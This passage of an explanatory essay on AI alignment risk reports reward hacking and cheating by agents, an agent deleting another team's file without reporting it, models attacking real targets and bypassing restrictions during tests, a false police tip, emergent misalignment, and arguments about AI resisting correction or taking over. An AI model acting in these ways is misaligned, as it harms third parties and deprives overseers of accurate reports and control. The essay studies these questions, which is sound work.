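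On a selected set of such questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended that AI enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misconduct, and it seems to have mattered whether the assistant was deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed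 normal without it, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

This is a good example of an unmodelled factor. A company that accidentally included a lot of bad code in its training data would probably have expected only bad code to result. It is also a problem for part of Pope's argument. He argues that people like ice cream because eating it rewards them, and that developers can avoid similar trouble by not rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope concedes that this isn't easy, but says that a learner rewarded for an action will simply tend to do similar things in future. Few people would have guessed that writing insecure code was similar, in this sense, to praising the enslavement of humanity.

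Later work made the effect look easier to cause and easier to reverse. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and dangerous sports advice instead of code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. But researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* says in its subtitle that narrow training "erodes" safety alignment. If so, the bad behaviour is partly an older tendency coming back.

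Yudkowsky wrote on X that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. If teaching a model one bad habit makes it worse in many other ways, its good qualities must be connected somehow, and teaching it some of them might also teach it the others. The experiment could reasonably count as either a good surprise or a bad one.

### Cheating by current models

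By late 2026 there was better evidence on how often current systems exploit gaps in what people ask of them, which researchers call reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

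The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
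| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates for three models from one company range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Cheating therefore can't be a fixed consequence of building AI out of neural networks. Some developers have found ways to make it rare, at least in situations like these. This supports Pope's view that misbehaviour is an engineering problem that developers can work on.

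GPT-6.2 Astra behaved properly in 99.2% of runs. This is a different measure from Pope's 99%, which was the chance that a training method produces a system with good values. A system without good values could also have a low cheating rate if it was good at recognizing tests or cheated only on harder tasks. At a cheating rate of 0.8% per task, an agent that did a million similar tasks would cheat on about 8,000 of them.

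Such rates can also rise when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

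In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because failures like these are far from independent, Pope's plan to have systems check one another looks less promising if the systems can see each other's work.

Cheating may also affect a model's behavior more generally. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later engaged in more serious misconduct. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the model produced the bad examples itself by cheating successfully.

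### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5's rate as nine in 43, which suggests that the model was involved in nine of the 10 and that the rate for all the others was one in 79. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

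AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with internet access on and some safeguards off, so the rate is limited evidence about products in ordinary use. The conditions matter less to why the model did it, since nobody had asked it to attack anyone outside the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

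The second result bears on Matthew Barnett's argument that models like GPT-4 can already supply a usable statement of human values. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about who would get hurt, but often acted against it while pursuing a task. It lacked a reliable connection between its answers and its actions, so a more complete description of human values wouldn't obviously have helped.

It isn't clear whether newer models are better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. Training could have improved, or the models could have realized they were being tested. Pope had this kind of dispute in mind when he said that alignment results rarely settle anything. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned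 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Random and systematic failures

The danger from a flaw also depends on whether it pushes a system the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors using a standard formula:

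average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Researchers have defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

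Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and leading models they studied, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Model size had mixed effects, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

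If they are right, that is moderately good news. A second attempt or a second system can often catch a random error, and an agent that is erratic over long tasks would struggle to carry out a complicated plan against people. But a random error can still be a disaster if the system is running something important, such as a power station.

The measure is also limited because behaviour can vary while the aim stays the same. In Kouremetis's experiment, some models searched the web for the answer and others probed the testing equipment. Measuring only their actions would show a lot of variation, even though all of them were trying to get a pass they hadn't earned. Vaid's agents copied one another's cheating, which is a systematic failure across the group even if each agent is erratic on its own. The research makes one consistent hidden goal seem less likely to explain today's failures, but it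 provides much less evidence about gaps that many different actions can exploit.

### What a tally of surprises leaves out

Counts of favourable and unfavourable surprises are an unreliable guide to the odds of each, because they depend heavily on who does the counting. Kouremetis reports that one earlier audit of a standard set of cybersecurity tasks found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. His own audit found it in 37.1% of passes. The three audits covered different models and used different denominators, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the hundredfold range is a reason not to trust any single figure.

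People also remember the ideas that worked. Pope lists almost a dozen approaches that researchers tried in the hope of improving AI, including networks that edit their own weights and simulated evolution of network designs, and says most don't work very well. These disappointments rarely appear in lists of surprises, because nobody was hurt and the researchers moved on. Including them would make unforeseen factors seem more likely to upset designers' plans, but it wouldn't make those factors seem more dangerous.

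There is no natural unit for counting surprises. The discovery that oversized networks generalize could count as one favourable surprise, or as thousands, one for each system that depends on it. Emergent misalignment could count as one unfavourable surprise, or as one for each kind of bad advice that produces it. If Yudkowsky's first reaction was right, it might be a favourable surprise instead.

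Most importantly, counting surprises gives them all equal weight, regardless of whether developers can recover from them. Ten favourable surprises for every unfavourable one would be a terrible ratio if developers couldn't recover from the unfavourable one. If they could, even a much worse ratio might be tolerable, as it was for early rockets.

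## Whether errors can be found and corrected in time

To recover from an error, people have to notice it and repair it before the harm becomes permanent. In most engineering they manage this, so an unmodelled factor leads to delays and extra expense, and the next version is better. Under the one-try condition they can't, because the first serious failure of a powerful enough AI would kill or disempower the people who would have learned from it.

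Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. But he thinks time is short, because he expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, about five more will be able to. He considers either a single try or a tight deadline alone a terrible challenge by historical standards.

Retries help even when people learn nothing from them. If a method has a 20% chance of working on each try, ten independent tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. A project with a single try needs a method with an 89% chance of working to do as well.

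A plan that gets only one try can still have good odds of success. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares having only one try at artificial superintelligence (ASI) to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for that, and France had no chance to rebuild the line. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

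Another commenter asked whether an AI trying to seize power would also get only one try. The commenter who had mentioned Germany doubted that people would respond to a failed attempt by taking lasting measures against later ones. If they didn't, AIs might get several tries while people got one. Either way, having only one try makes failure more serious but doesn't show how likely it is, so a separate argument is needed that the task is hard.

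### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing AI with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe, which is a much less demanding goal than human flourishing.

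Engineers cannot fully test a space probe in the conditions where it has to work, and after launch nobody can repair it by hand. For this reason, the engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, designed the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact.

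A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this was a mistake made on Earth, which more care could have prevented. That is probably true, but the engineers had to take that care before sending the update. The case also shows that a repair system can itself have faults, and can't repair anything once they disable it.

Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993 after 11 months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, slowly built up in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown many probes, but its tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

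Nuclear reactors illustrate speed, self-amplification and a narrow margin for error. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons lasted a ten-thousandth of a second and was 0.1% larger than the last, the power would grow more than 20,000-fold in a second. Operators can control a uranium reactor only because about 0.65% of the neutrons appear late, typically by several seconds. As long as the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing, the same 0.1% excess raises the power by only about 1% per second. Above an excess of roughly 0.65%, the reaction can grow without them, too fast for any operator to react in time.

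The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a safety test, and as with Viking, the means of correction made things worse. Its operators had let it become unstable, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods with graphite tips entered the core and briefly strengthened the reaction.

Chernobyl is a weaker example of an unknown failure mode. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports how this type of reactor could explode in circumstances like those of the accident. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive, so they banned those circumstances in the manuals instead. But the control room didn't display the number operators needed to tell how close the reactor was to them, and a computer in another building had to calculate it. If this account is right, some people knew about the danger, but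 the operators didn't get that knowledge in a form they could use.

Some computer security flaws come from edge cases, which are rare conditions that the designer didn't consider. A program might reserve space for a name of up to 100 characters and work for years, until an attacker enters 200 and the extra characters overwrite memory that controls what the program does next. Testing with ordinary names wouldn't reveal the flaw. An AI system under enough optimization pressure may find such gaps even if it isn't hostile.

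All three comparisons come from fields where people eventually succeeded. NASA put copies of several Mars Observer instruments on its next orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, which worked for nine years. Yudkowsky answers that these engineers understood their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs. He says NASA's methods help only with designs that ought to work for well-understood reasons. The same engineers could not have made a contagious virus that stops people from ageing in 1970, however careful they were, and he thinks a safe superintelligence is closer to the virus than to the probe.

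*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* expresses doubt that one project would be untestable, irreversible, opaque and several other bad things all at once. The doubt is reasonable, but the first two problems share a cause. If an AI is powerful enough to take control permanently, its failure is irreversible, and nobody can safely test how it would behave with that power. Opacity is a separate problem, which researchers may be able to reduce.

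### The Starship explosion

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched Starship, the most powerful rocket ever built, on its first full test flight. It went out of control and blew up about four minutes later. Nobody was hurt, but its engines tore up the launch pad and threw dust over inhabited areas. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that anyone whose most powerful rocket ever doesn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight isn't qualified to run an AGI company, and that no other human is qualified either.

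Many people took this as a criticism of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. The investor Paul Graham replied that the trade-off between risks was completely different in the two cases. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, pointed out that Musk's plans didn't depend on succeeding the first time. Yudkowsky agreed that he had explained himself badly and that SpaceX was right not to aim for a perfect first launch. His argument was about human ability. A species that could build a working superintelligence in a hurry on its first attempt would also solve much easier problems on the first attempt, so its Starship wouldn't have exploded.

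A commenter on LessWrong thought the argument failed even if safe AI and a perfect first launch are equally difficult. In the commenter's view, the difficulty depends on how much more it would cost to succeed the first time without testing any rocket of similar size. If it would cost 10% more, the problem is real but manageable. If it would cost twice as much, the problem is serious, but doom is far from certain. If it would cost ten times as much, someone has to solve a hard political problem. SpaceX's choice to learn by failing suggests that avoiding every failure would have cost at least 1% more, or maybe 10%, but it is weak evidence about whether the cost would have been ten times higher. The commenter guessed that the true figure was well above 10%, but did not base that guess on this launch.

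Another commenter replied that reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% might take ten times the money and time, so a project that must never fail would need an infinite budget. This commenter added that they write very reliable code, but almost never on the first try. The first commenter agreed that experiments are essential, and said the mistake was treating "can't retry if you fail" as "no opportunity to experiment".

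The explosion seems to be weak evidence. A company that could guarantee a perfect first flight might still launch early, because losing an uncrewed rocket costs less than a year of work. A better test is a first flight on which failure was unacceptable, such as the space shuttle's first orbital flight in April 1981, which carried two astronauts even though NASA had not flown it uncrewed. They landed safely, although the pressure wave at ignition was far stronger than engineers had predicted. People can therefore succeed at a hard problem on the first try, with a lot of money and some luck, even when they are wrong about something. That success did not prove the design safe, since two of the shuttle's 135 missions killed everyone on board.

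Yudkowsky could draw a further point from the launch pad example. SpaceX was planning a stronger pad but launched before it was built, even though no competitor was close behind. AI developers are in a much tighter race, so they might not be willing to pay even 10% more to succeed on the first try.

### Learning from weaker models

Much of the dispute is about what the one-try condition means. Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing useful before then. Joe Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Sam Marks also stressed that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in his 2026 essay. He accepts that people learn something from experiments on weaker systems but doubts that they learn enough. One commenter replied that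 the disagreement is then about how much people can learn, and that the essay has no argument that could settle this.

Suppose a superintelligence could have 20 serious alignment problems, and experiments on weaker models give developers a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance of catching all 20 is about 12%. But if each missed problem has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 82%. The experiments are equally informative in both calculations, so whether they are enough depends on how many mistakes a powerful system can make without causing a disaster.

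The case for gradual correction is that capability grows in steps, so each new model tests whether what worked on the previous one still works. In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher describes AI systems that first do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, and later manage teams. A tendency to deceive might grow from one generation to the next, but people would probably notice it well before any system could take over. For it to stay hidden, every generation would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If disaster came anyway, the researcher thinks it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

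A participant in the same discussion added that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ in some way, so pointing out a difference doesn't show that it matters. More time would also help. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

The case against starts from the difference between the period when AI can't yet kill everyone and the period when it could succeed if it tried, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "Before" and "After". No gradual process removes this difference. Their book's online supplement imagines making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he could be trusted to rule a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.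 The same problem can arise even if an AI has no long-held secret plan. A system that has never had a realistic chance to seize power may never have considered it, in which case nobody can observe what it would decide.

Researchers can try to make late problems appear early by convincing a model in a simulation that it has the opportunity that would trigger them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that for this to work, researchers must foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one. The first condition is the hardest to meet for unknown failure modes, because researchers can't reproduce a problem they haven't imagined. The supplement adds that an AI's mind may change a lot as it becomes a superintelligence, so researchers would also be relying on an untested theory of how it changes.

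Neither side can settle this with current models, but the gradual view is easier to test. It predicts visible failures that grow in size, and there have been plenty. Its weak point is the assumption that people will respond by fixing the causes. The opposing view is hard to test because it concerns problems that appear only when testing is no longer safe. This makes very high confidence in it hard to justify, but it isn't a reason to reject the view.

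There may also be more than one critical try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that after the first dangerous system come a second and a third, and that the risk from each has to shrink fast enough for safety to last. Suppose the risks are independent and run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving 99 systems is then 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more are built. If the risks are instead the squares of those numbers (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the chance of surviving never falls below one half.

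### Two cases from autumn 2026

OpenAI caught a flawed model before releasing it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

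This is how gradual correction should work. Tests revealed a problem, the company accepted a delay, and a better-behaved model followed within about two months. But OpenAI had already built and run GPT-6.1 Astra by the time the tests revealed the problem. Withholding a release protects the public from a model that would be dangerous for customers to use, but not from one that could escape or cause a disaster during testing.

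Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer has removed a problem or only its symptoms. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a 2017 list by a MIRI researcher, warns that a team which keeps removing symptoms will eventually stop its alarms from going off without making the system safe. The list also describes errors that could take months to repair after the team finds them, though these are guesses about future systems. In one imagined case, the team stops a system from thinking about how to deceive people, and the system loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. In another, the team wants an alarm that goes off when the system has a certain kind of thought, but must first rewrite much of the system's code because it wasn't designed for such monitoring.

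Anthropic's experience was less reassuring. On 9 October 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

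In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little harm because the site marked it as spam, but detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A false tip isn't a subtle failure, and the model was neither new nor especially powerful, yet the response took about as long as OpenAI took to replace a whole model. The delay matters for the one-try condition because a correction process this slow is good enough only for errors that stay small for two months.

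Some of the actions also happened during evaluations, as did Claude Mythos 5's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's test. People run tests to find errors before they cause harm, but a test realistic enough to be informative can give a system real opportunities to do harm. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like actual use.

### Designs that expect mistakes

If designers can't list every error in advance, they can try to build systems that people can still correct when errors appear. This is difficult because a system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist correction. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, letting people change the goal would mean making less money.

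A system's doubt about its goal can reverse this incentive, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 with a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a system estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it lets a well-informed person veto the plan, the expected value is 6, because the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

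The advantage disappears if the system is certain that its plan is good, or if the person is wrong too often. In this example, the system does better by ignoring a person who misjudges more than 40% of plans. A system that is overconfident in a mistaken objective would therefore resist correction when people most needed to correct it. For this reason, some researchers want a system to accept correction even when it is sure that people are wrong.

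Another approach is to give systems limited tasks. An AI that translates one contract, with no internet access and no role in choosing its next job, can mistranslate the contract without getting much else wrong. Like the limits on optimization discussed earlier, this restricts the damage from errors that nobody has identified. Yudkowsky objects that someone else will build a more powerful system anyway. He notes that a sponge is very safe, but that making one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. This is an objection to relying on limited tasks alone, and it is weaker if governments can restrain the competitor. One commenter on his essay suggested pausing at about the level of AGI, where a mistake might produce something like a new criminal organization, which people could survive and learn from. The commenter added that this would require worldwide cooperation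 and a correct judgement of where that level is.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) sets out values but also asks Claude to place not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that training is still far from perfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, possibly without knowing it. People need to be able to find and correct these before they spread or do harm. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent people from stopping or retraining it.

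Someone who reasons this way accepts the first premise of the argument from unknown failure modes and tries to keep the fourth from becoming true. Deferring to people will sometimes lead to a worse decision if Claude's values are good, but it could prevent a catastrophe if they are subtly bad. As long as nobody can reliably tell which is the case, it seems worth accepting some worse decisions, provided that the people correcting Claude are reasonably trustworthy.

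Developers instil a model's willingness to accept correction with the same imperfect training whose errors it is meant to guard against. Suppose training gives a model bad values 5% of the time and, independently, fails to make it accept correction 5% of the time. One model in 400 would then have both failures. If half of the models with bad values also resist correction, one in 40 would have both. The Claude models that worked around restrictions in 2026 are a reason to take the higher figure seriously, although at least one of them, Haiku 4.5, came out before Anthropic published the current constitution.

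## Whether high concern is justified without a specific failure mechanism

Someone who worries about AI failures that nobody can describe may conclude, in increasing order of strength, that nobody can show a powerful AI system to be safe, that the risk is large enough to act on, or that failure is nearly certain. MIRI's research leadership is close to the strongest view, since it puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

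The first conclusion, that nobody can show the system is safe, requires only that designers will be wrong about something and that no existing test would reveal every serious error. It doesn't depend on whether errors usually do harm or how narrow the target is.

The second requires a probability of failure that isn't tiny, though failure doesn't have to be more likely than success. It also requires a harm that people couldn't easily undo, so it depends on a moderate version of the one-try condition.

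The third conclusion requires a strong form of every premise. Errors must be large enough to miss the target, training must do little to favour good goals, and people must have almost no chance to correct what goes wrong. If each of the argument's four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, all four would be true only 41% of the time. For that figure to reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 97%. These calculations leave out the fallback rate, which is the chance of failing even if the argument is unsound. A 41% chance of disaster is far below near-certainty, but it is more than enough to support the second conclusion.

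### Predicting the result of a chess game but not the moves

The usual example of a predictable outcome with an unpredictable path is a novice playing chess against a champion. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have known all its moves in advance, but they did know that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the more we trust a program's skill, the more confident we are about the result and the less confident about its next move.

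A chess novice facing a much stronger player can reasonably expect to lose without being able to say how. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, has described the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

However, the novice knows that the program is playing against them. If the same program chose the novice's moves, the novice would beat the world champion, again without being able to explain how. Great skill makes it easier to predict that a system will achieve its aims, but the dispute is about what an AI's aims will be. The chess example therefore supports the claim that a powerful AI with bad aims would defeat people, but gives almost no support to the claim that its aims will be bad.

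MIRI argues that resources, control and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goal would end up competing with people for them. That may be correct, but it is still a failure mechanism, though a very general one, and critics can dispute it as they would any other.

The rules of chess also limit what the novice has to fear. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. Nobody has a complete list of the moves available in the real world, so humans are worse off there than the novice is at chess.

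### Chess with unequal sides

Chess players also start with equal pieces, while an AI might start with far fewer resources than its opponents. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after removing some of its pieces. By titotal's estimate, an amateur at the blogger's level would win an even game about once in 1.3 million tries.

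When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, and when it played without two bishops, the games split about evenly. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed roughly 30 more to win one. A large enough material advantage therefore overcame a huge gap in skill, but a slightly smaller one rarely did.

Stockfish may have made this look too easy, because it chooses moves assuming its opponent will reply well. A program that expects mistakes can set traps that a human will probably fall into, even though a perfect player would avoid them. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions trained for games with missing pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a player would need an online rating of about 2,550 to break even with Leela in fast games when it starts without its queen.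 titotal's online rating for fast games was 1,200.

People do better against Leela in slower games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela only broke even when it started without two knights, with one win, three draws and one loss. It did much better when its opponent had an extra rook, and the human players had to play almost perfectly to win. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength, partly because people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder game.

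titotal's conclusion is that people might defeat a much more intelligent AI if they caught it early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers. A commenter replied that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself at its weakest moment. Both could be true. The human advantage in resources is real, but people can use it only after they notice that there is a contest.

Another difference is that chess has no luck. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that in a world as noisy as ours, greater intelligence might help only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle. Some noise is impossible to predict. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so that after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball bounces off. But a good pinball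 player watches the ball and hits it again, without needing to predict 12 bounces ahead, and an AI could handle an unpredictable world in the same way.

A dominant player doesn't have to be perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as winning, though a person can easily see it's a draw. Finding a weakness like this in an AI would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that people could exploit it.

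### Asking the builder for evidence

In many industries, the builder has to provide evidence of safety before anyone else has to explain how an accident could happen. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. British law now requires the operator of an offshore installation to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified the major hazards and controlled the risks. Drug regulators require trials of a new medicine even if nobody has suggested how it might harm patients.

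MIRI wants a comparable rule for superintelligence, under which nobody would build it at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. The argument for such a rule relies only on the first conclusion, that nobody can yet show the system is safe.

A burden of proof is a rule about what to do while evidence is missing, and doesn't make any outcome more probable. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without predicting that it will poison people. Requiring proof of safety makes sense when wrongly approving something would be much worse than wrongly delaying it. That condition is plausible for a system that could take control permanently, but much less so for one that translates contracts.

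A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, called disputes about the burden of proof "null hypothesis football". One side treats the risk as zero until someone proves the danger and the other assumes danger until someone proves safety, but neither assumption is an estimate of the risk.

A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe, and the official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed this danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Developers writing a safety case for a superintelligence could easily make a similar assumption because weaker models had behaved well for years.

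Demanding proof of safety can also rule out the experiments that would supply it, unless people can run those experiments on a small scale. Nobody could have proved in 1903 that aeroplanes would be safe, and the evidence that made them safer came from flying them. Relying on small-scale experiments again raises the question of how much we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones.

### Estimating how many failures are missing from the list

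Another reason for concern without a mechanism is that a list of known failure modes is only a sample from a longer list. Statisticians have ways to estimate how much is missing. One, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f / N

where N is the number of failures on record and f is the number of kinds that appear only once. Suppose a company has recorded 400 failures, and 20 kinds of failure appear exactly once. About 5% of future failures should then be of a kind that nobody has recorded. Intuitively, if testers are still finding many things only once, they probably haven't finished finding things.

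A second method compares two independent searches. If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are still undiscovered. If both teams have the same training and blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

These methods can justify concern about failures that nobody can name, and they would be quite useful to a company that kept good records. But they estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, not how severe they are. Most of the unforeseen factors in rockets and viruses did little harm. The methods also assume that future failures come from the same source as past ones. A model that can do something new can fail in a new way that no record of earlier models' failures includes. The estimates are therefore least reliable for large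 jumps in ability, which are also the main worry.

### The charge that the argument can't be tested

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a detailed attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book relies on parables and analogies where it should have evidence. Its main chapter on why AI would have bad goals includes a fictional dialogue between aliens and stories about an invented AI company but, they say, almost no research on real systems.

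Barnett and colleagues expect a theory about how training works to predict something about the systems that training has already produced, though they don't expect anyone to produce a dangerous superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training rewards a chatbot for sounding friendly, so its friendliness is little evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. Poisoning is one of many possible motives for sharing food, but they argue that nobody should take it seriously without specific evidence.

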